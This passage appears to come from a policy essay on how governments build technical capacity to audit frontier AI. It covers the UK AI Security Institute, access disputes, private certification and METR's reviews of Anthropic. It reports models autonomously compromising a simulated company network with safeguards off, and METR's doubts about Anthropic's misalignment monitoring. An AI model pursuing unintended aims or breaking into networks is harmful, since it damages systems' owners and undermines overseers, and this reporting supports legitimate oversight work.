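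The institute hired much of its leadership from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining a civil service salary with a technical allowance. That is well above normal government pay but far below what leading AI companies offer. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) still credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government. The chance to work on unreleased models, which few regulators can offer, probably helps it recruit.

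The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also provides its testing software, Inspect, for free, and other governments' institutes and independent testers now use it. A small regulator that wants to test a model therefore doesn't have to write its own software first.

### A test on a simulated company network

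The institute's best-known recent work is a test of whether AI can break into a company's computers without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no weaknesses planted by its designers.

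On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty.

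The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. The institute was measuring the most the models can do, which a government needs to know to plan its defences.

This is good evidence that public bodies need not fall behind. The April test became too easy within months, but the institute had a harder one ready. It also tested the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

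However, finding a danger is easier than ruling one out. A model that fails to break into a simulated network might succeed with better instructions or on a different network. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

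### Access that depends on agreement

No law requires developers to show the institute anything. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which summarises a Politico report, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". The two companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the public two days before the Politico report.

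The US government reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even an interruption that short may be longer than the time between a model's completion and its launch, and a test before release is useful mainly because the developer can still change or delay the model.

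In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal power to obtain models and to stop their release. The House of Commons committee praised the institute's work but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that any action will follow if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

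Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the argument that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone. A developer could delay or skip a British launch to avoid a test. But the EU has given its AI Office the power to test models, and the big American developers still sell there. Britain also briefly lost early access in September without passing any law, which suggests that relying on goodwill carries the same risk.

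A British law would have given the companies a reason to refuse the US government's request in the September dispute, or at least to ask for an exception. It would not have settled the dispute by itself, because the companies would have faced both a legal duty in Britain and a conflicting request from the US government.

### Developers' models and deployers' systems

The institute studies what developers build, but most of the failures in the earlier cases happened when an organisation used a system. A British bank might build a loan tool on a model that the institute has tested thoroughly. Those tests might show that the model is good at hacking or gives dangerous advice on chemistry, but not whether the bank's tool marks down applicants from one part of town, because that depends on the bank's data, instructions and cutoff.

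Ministers intended this division of labour. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In 2022, staff at those regulators described feeling unready.

The institute has also moved towards national security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, took the change of name and a partnership with a defence laboratory as signs that the government was turning to military and security uses. The AI Security Institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, which may well help it get a minister's attention but doesn't help a hospital that wants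 to check a sepsis model.

The institute could not help regulators much by lending them staff. If it divided 100 technical people among the 19 regulators that ministers have asked for AI plans, each would get about five and nobody would be left to test frontier models. It could more easily share methods. For example, a version of Inspect with ready-made tests for loan or recruitment tools would be useful to several regulators.

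### Shared teams, audit offices and government technologists

Other governments and regulators have tried different ways to supply technical skill, and the results depended heavily on what their teams were allowed to examine.

| Team | Approximate size | Output | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Small central team, plus staff of four regulators | Joint papers on auditing algorithms; an advice service for companies | Still running; the advice pilot ended after a year, in 2025 |
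| Data unit of the UK Competition and Markets Authority | 50 people in 2022 | Tools for finding breaches of consumer law; analysis for investigations | Still running |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | 300 people, few of them AI specialists | Check of nine government algorithms in 2022 | Surveyed 433 government AI systems in 2024 |
| 18F, US | 90 people | Websites and shared software for federal agencies | Closed in March 2025 |
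| US Digital Service | 200 people | Repairs to failing public services | Renamed the US DOGE Service in January 2025; lost dozens of staff |

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the cheapest of these. Its four members share research and train graduates together, and from 2024 a company could send one query about a new product to all four. But the forum has no powers of its own, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model. If its researchers find a promising way to test recommendation algorithms, they still need one of the four regulators to use it.

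The competition authority's data unit works inside a regulator that can demand evidence. For a study of online advertising published in 2020, the authority wanted to know whether seeing many more searches gave Google an advantage over Microsoft's Bing. It obtained a week of British search data from both companies, and its own data scientists compared them. The comparison required legal power to obtain data that few outside researchers could have got, and technical staff to do analysis that a team of lawyers could hardly have done.

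Parliament has since given the authority power, under a 2024 Act, to order the largest technology companies to test or demonstrate their systems. The AI Security Institute lacks this combination of in-house skill and a right to demand tests. However, the Act covers competition and applies only to companies that the authority has formally designated.

In 2021 the Dutch audit office published a checklist for algorithms, covering who is responsible for them, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The following year it applied the checklist to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Six fell short of at least one basic requirement. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime was likely.

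The auditors did this largely with documents and interviews, which is further evidence that an overseer need not use AI to audit it. An audit office also has a legal right to see how government bodies work, and because it is independent of ministers, it has little reason to hide bad results. If it had checked the childcare benefits model in 2014, it might have noticed that the model used citizenship as an input. However, it chose the nine algorithms rather than sampling at random, so a third is not an estimate of how many Dutch algorithms are sound. It also has no remit to audit how a private bank scores loans.

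The American teams had the most staff with experience of building software, but their job was to help agencies build and buy it. 18F was part of the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, and the US Digital Service was part of the president's office. Both contributed to Direct File, a free online service for filing tax returns, which the government dropped for the 2026 filing season. Their decline probably made agencies slower to adopt technology, but it did much less direct damage to the oversight of companies, which was never their main work.

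What happened to the American teams shows how fragile such teams can be. A new administration could rename one and close the other within six weeks of taking office because no statute set out their duties. The British institute has no founding statute either. It has kept its funding under both Conservative and Labour governments, but the American teams also kept theirs under both parties until 2025.

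The institute's nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has also relied on agreements with developers, and the public knows little about the rules for federal testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalised a voluntary framework in August without publishing it.

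### The case for private auditors

If governments adapt too slowly, perhaps private bodies should audit AI developers instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several such bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would have met a heightened standard of care, and in exchange nobody could sue it in tort (for civil wrongs such as negligence) over a customer's misuse of its model. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to trick pensioners, for example, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

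Ball bases the proposal on a version of the slow-adopter argument's first premise, contending that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt well or quickly enough while AI is changing so fast. Several private bodies could try different standards and compete on cost and method, and they could presumably pay market salaries. Ball would also certify companies rather than individual models, because developers alter their models almost weekly and any technical definition of the frontier soon goes out of date.

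The UK AI Security Institute partly counters the premise that public bodies are slow to adapt to technology, since it grew from one specialist to a hundred in about three years. Ball also observes that only a few firms build frontier systems, so the state can oversee them by law without a huge increase in its capacity. This supports the case for a public auditor as much as the case for private certifiers.

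The small number of developers makes the payment problem worse. If six developers divided their business equally among three certifiers, each certifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. It may then find it hard to fail either client, and a developer can hint that a rival certifier is more reasonable. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the certifiers. But officials who cannot judge a model will struggle to tell whether a certifier has been too lenient, so the government still needs some of the skill the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

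The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment, central payment and rechecks can greatly reduce this conflict of interest. They would also remove much of the competition that Ball values, because developers could no longer choose their auditor.

Voluntary membership is another weakness. Suppose certification costs a developer $5 million a year, including the safety work it requires. A developer that expects to lose $20 million a year in lawsuits over misuse will join, but one that expects to lose $1 million won't. If courts seldom hold developers liable for what customers do, developers have little reason to join.

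A related idea, a self-regulatory body for AI, has more support from the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in summer 2026, using as his model FINRA, the industry-funded supervisor of American brokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA works only because Congress passed laws for it to enforce and the SEC supervises it. They cite the campaign group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI version without an agency to supervise it would probably be weaker.

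Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. California's system is closer to Ball's, because the state decides who is fit to do the work. In Illinois, it will matter a good deal whether a developer can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit organisation that measures AI time horizons, has gone further than most outside reviewers to stay independent of developers. It says it accepts no payment from them for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs a developer's permission to see anything that is not public.

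In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

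A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability may not hold for long. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released in July 2027 could manage software tasks about ten times as long as one released in July 2026.

Anthropic showed METR some examples that it left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, with no way to tell.

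The November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this conclusion on what it expected of future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

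Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and a company that only wanted to protect its image would probably not have let METR publish such critical conclusions. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and Anthropic decided both what METR saw and what the public saw.

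Bank supervision offers a way around this. Examiners read records that would help a bank's competitors, and the law requires them to keep those records secret. A public auditor with similar duties could read the full evidence and check METR's conclusions without publishing anything that would help a rival. It could also repeat the check the following year without needing the developer's invitation.

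### Staff and access for a public auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct estimate of what such an auditor would need. It compares nine American systems of auditing, in industries including aviation, finance, telecommunications and medical software. Governments tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe or poorly understood, the evidence was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, or the industry had few companies. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors do most of this and the government checks the auditors.

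Frontier AI has most of the features associated with public auditing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially "white-box" tests, in which the auditor can examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which allow a partial view. Private firms under public oversight could handle "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and audits of a company's management and security.

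They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for this, as in nuclear safety, with extensive access to developers' models and facilities. By that estimate, the British institute is close to the size needed, while the EU's AI Office, with about 40 people working on safety, is far too small. The researchers call their figures rough first approximations, and they did not measure whether the nine systems work well. The estimate dates from 2024, before AI agents began to cause serious incidents, so it may now be too low.

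Ramzanali and Lenhart argued on 2 December 2026 that the United States should create a new expert agency. They compare American technology law to software that programmers have patched so often that each new feature is harder to add than the last. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for foreign trade, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government had power over the company but no settled process for deciding when to use it.

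The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, as well as competition and data protection. This broad remit has some advantages, because the same few companies often control the data, the cloud computing and the models. But it could also spread specialists thinly, as some European governments have done by dividing AI work among many authorities. A new agency would also face the usual federal pay scales and budget cycle unless Congress exempted it. Britain partly exempted its institute from normal pay limits by paying technical allowances.

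The UK AI Security Institute has the skill and tools for an audit, and because taxpayers fund it, it has less reason to please developers than a certifier they pay. But it lacks legal power, and it has access to evidence only while developers and the US government agree. The institute adopted the technology early, so slow adoption caused neither problem. METR had much the same problem at Anthropic, and private certifiers chosen and paid by developers would also lack a reliable incentive to report the truth. British regulators of banks and hospitals have legal power but too little technical skill, and slow adoption may be part of the reason.
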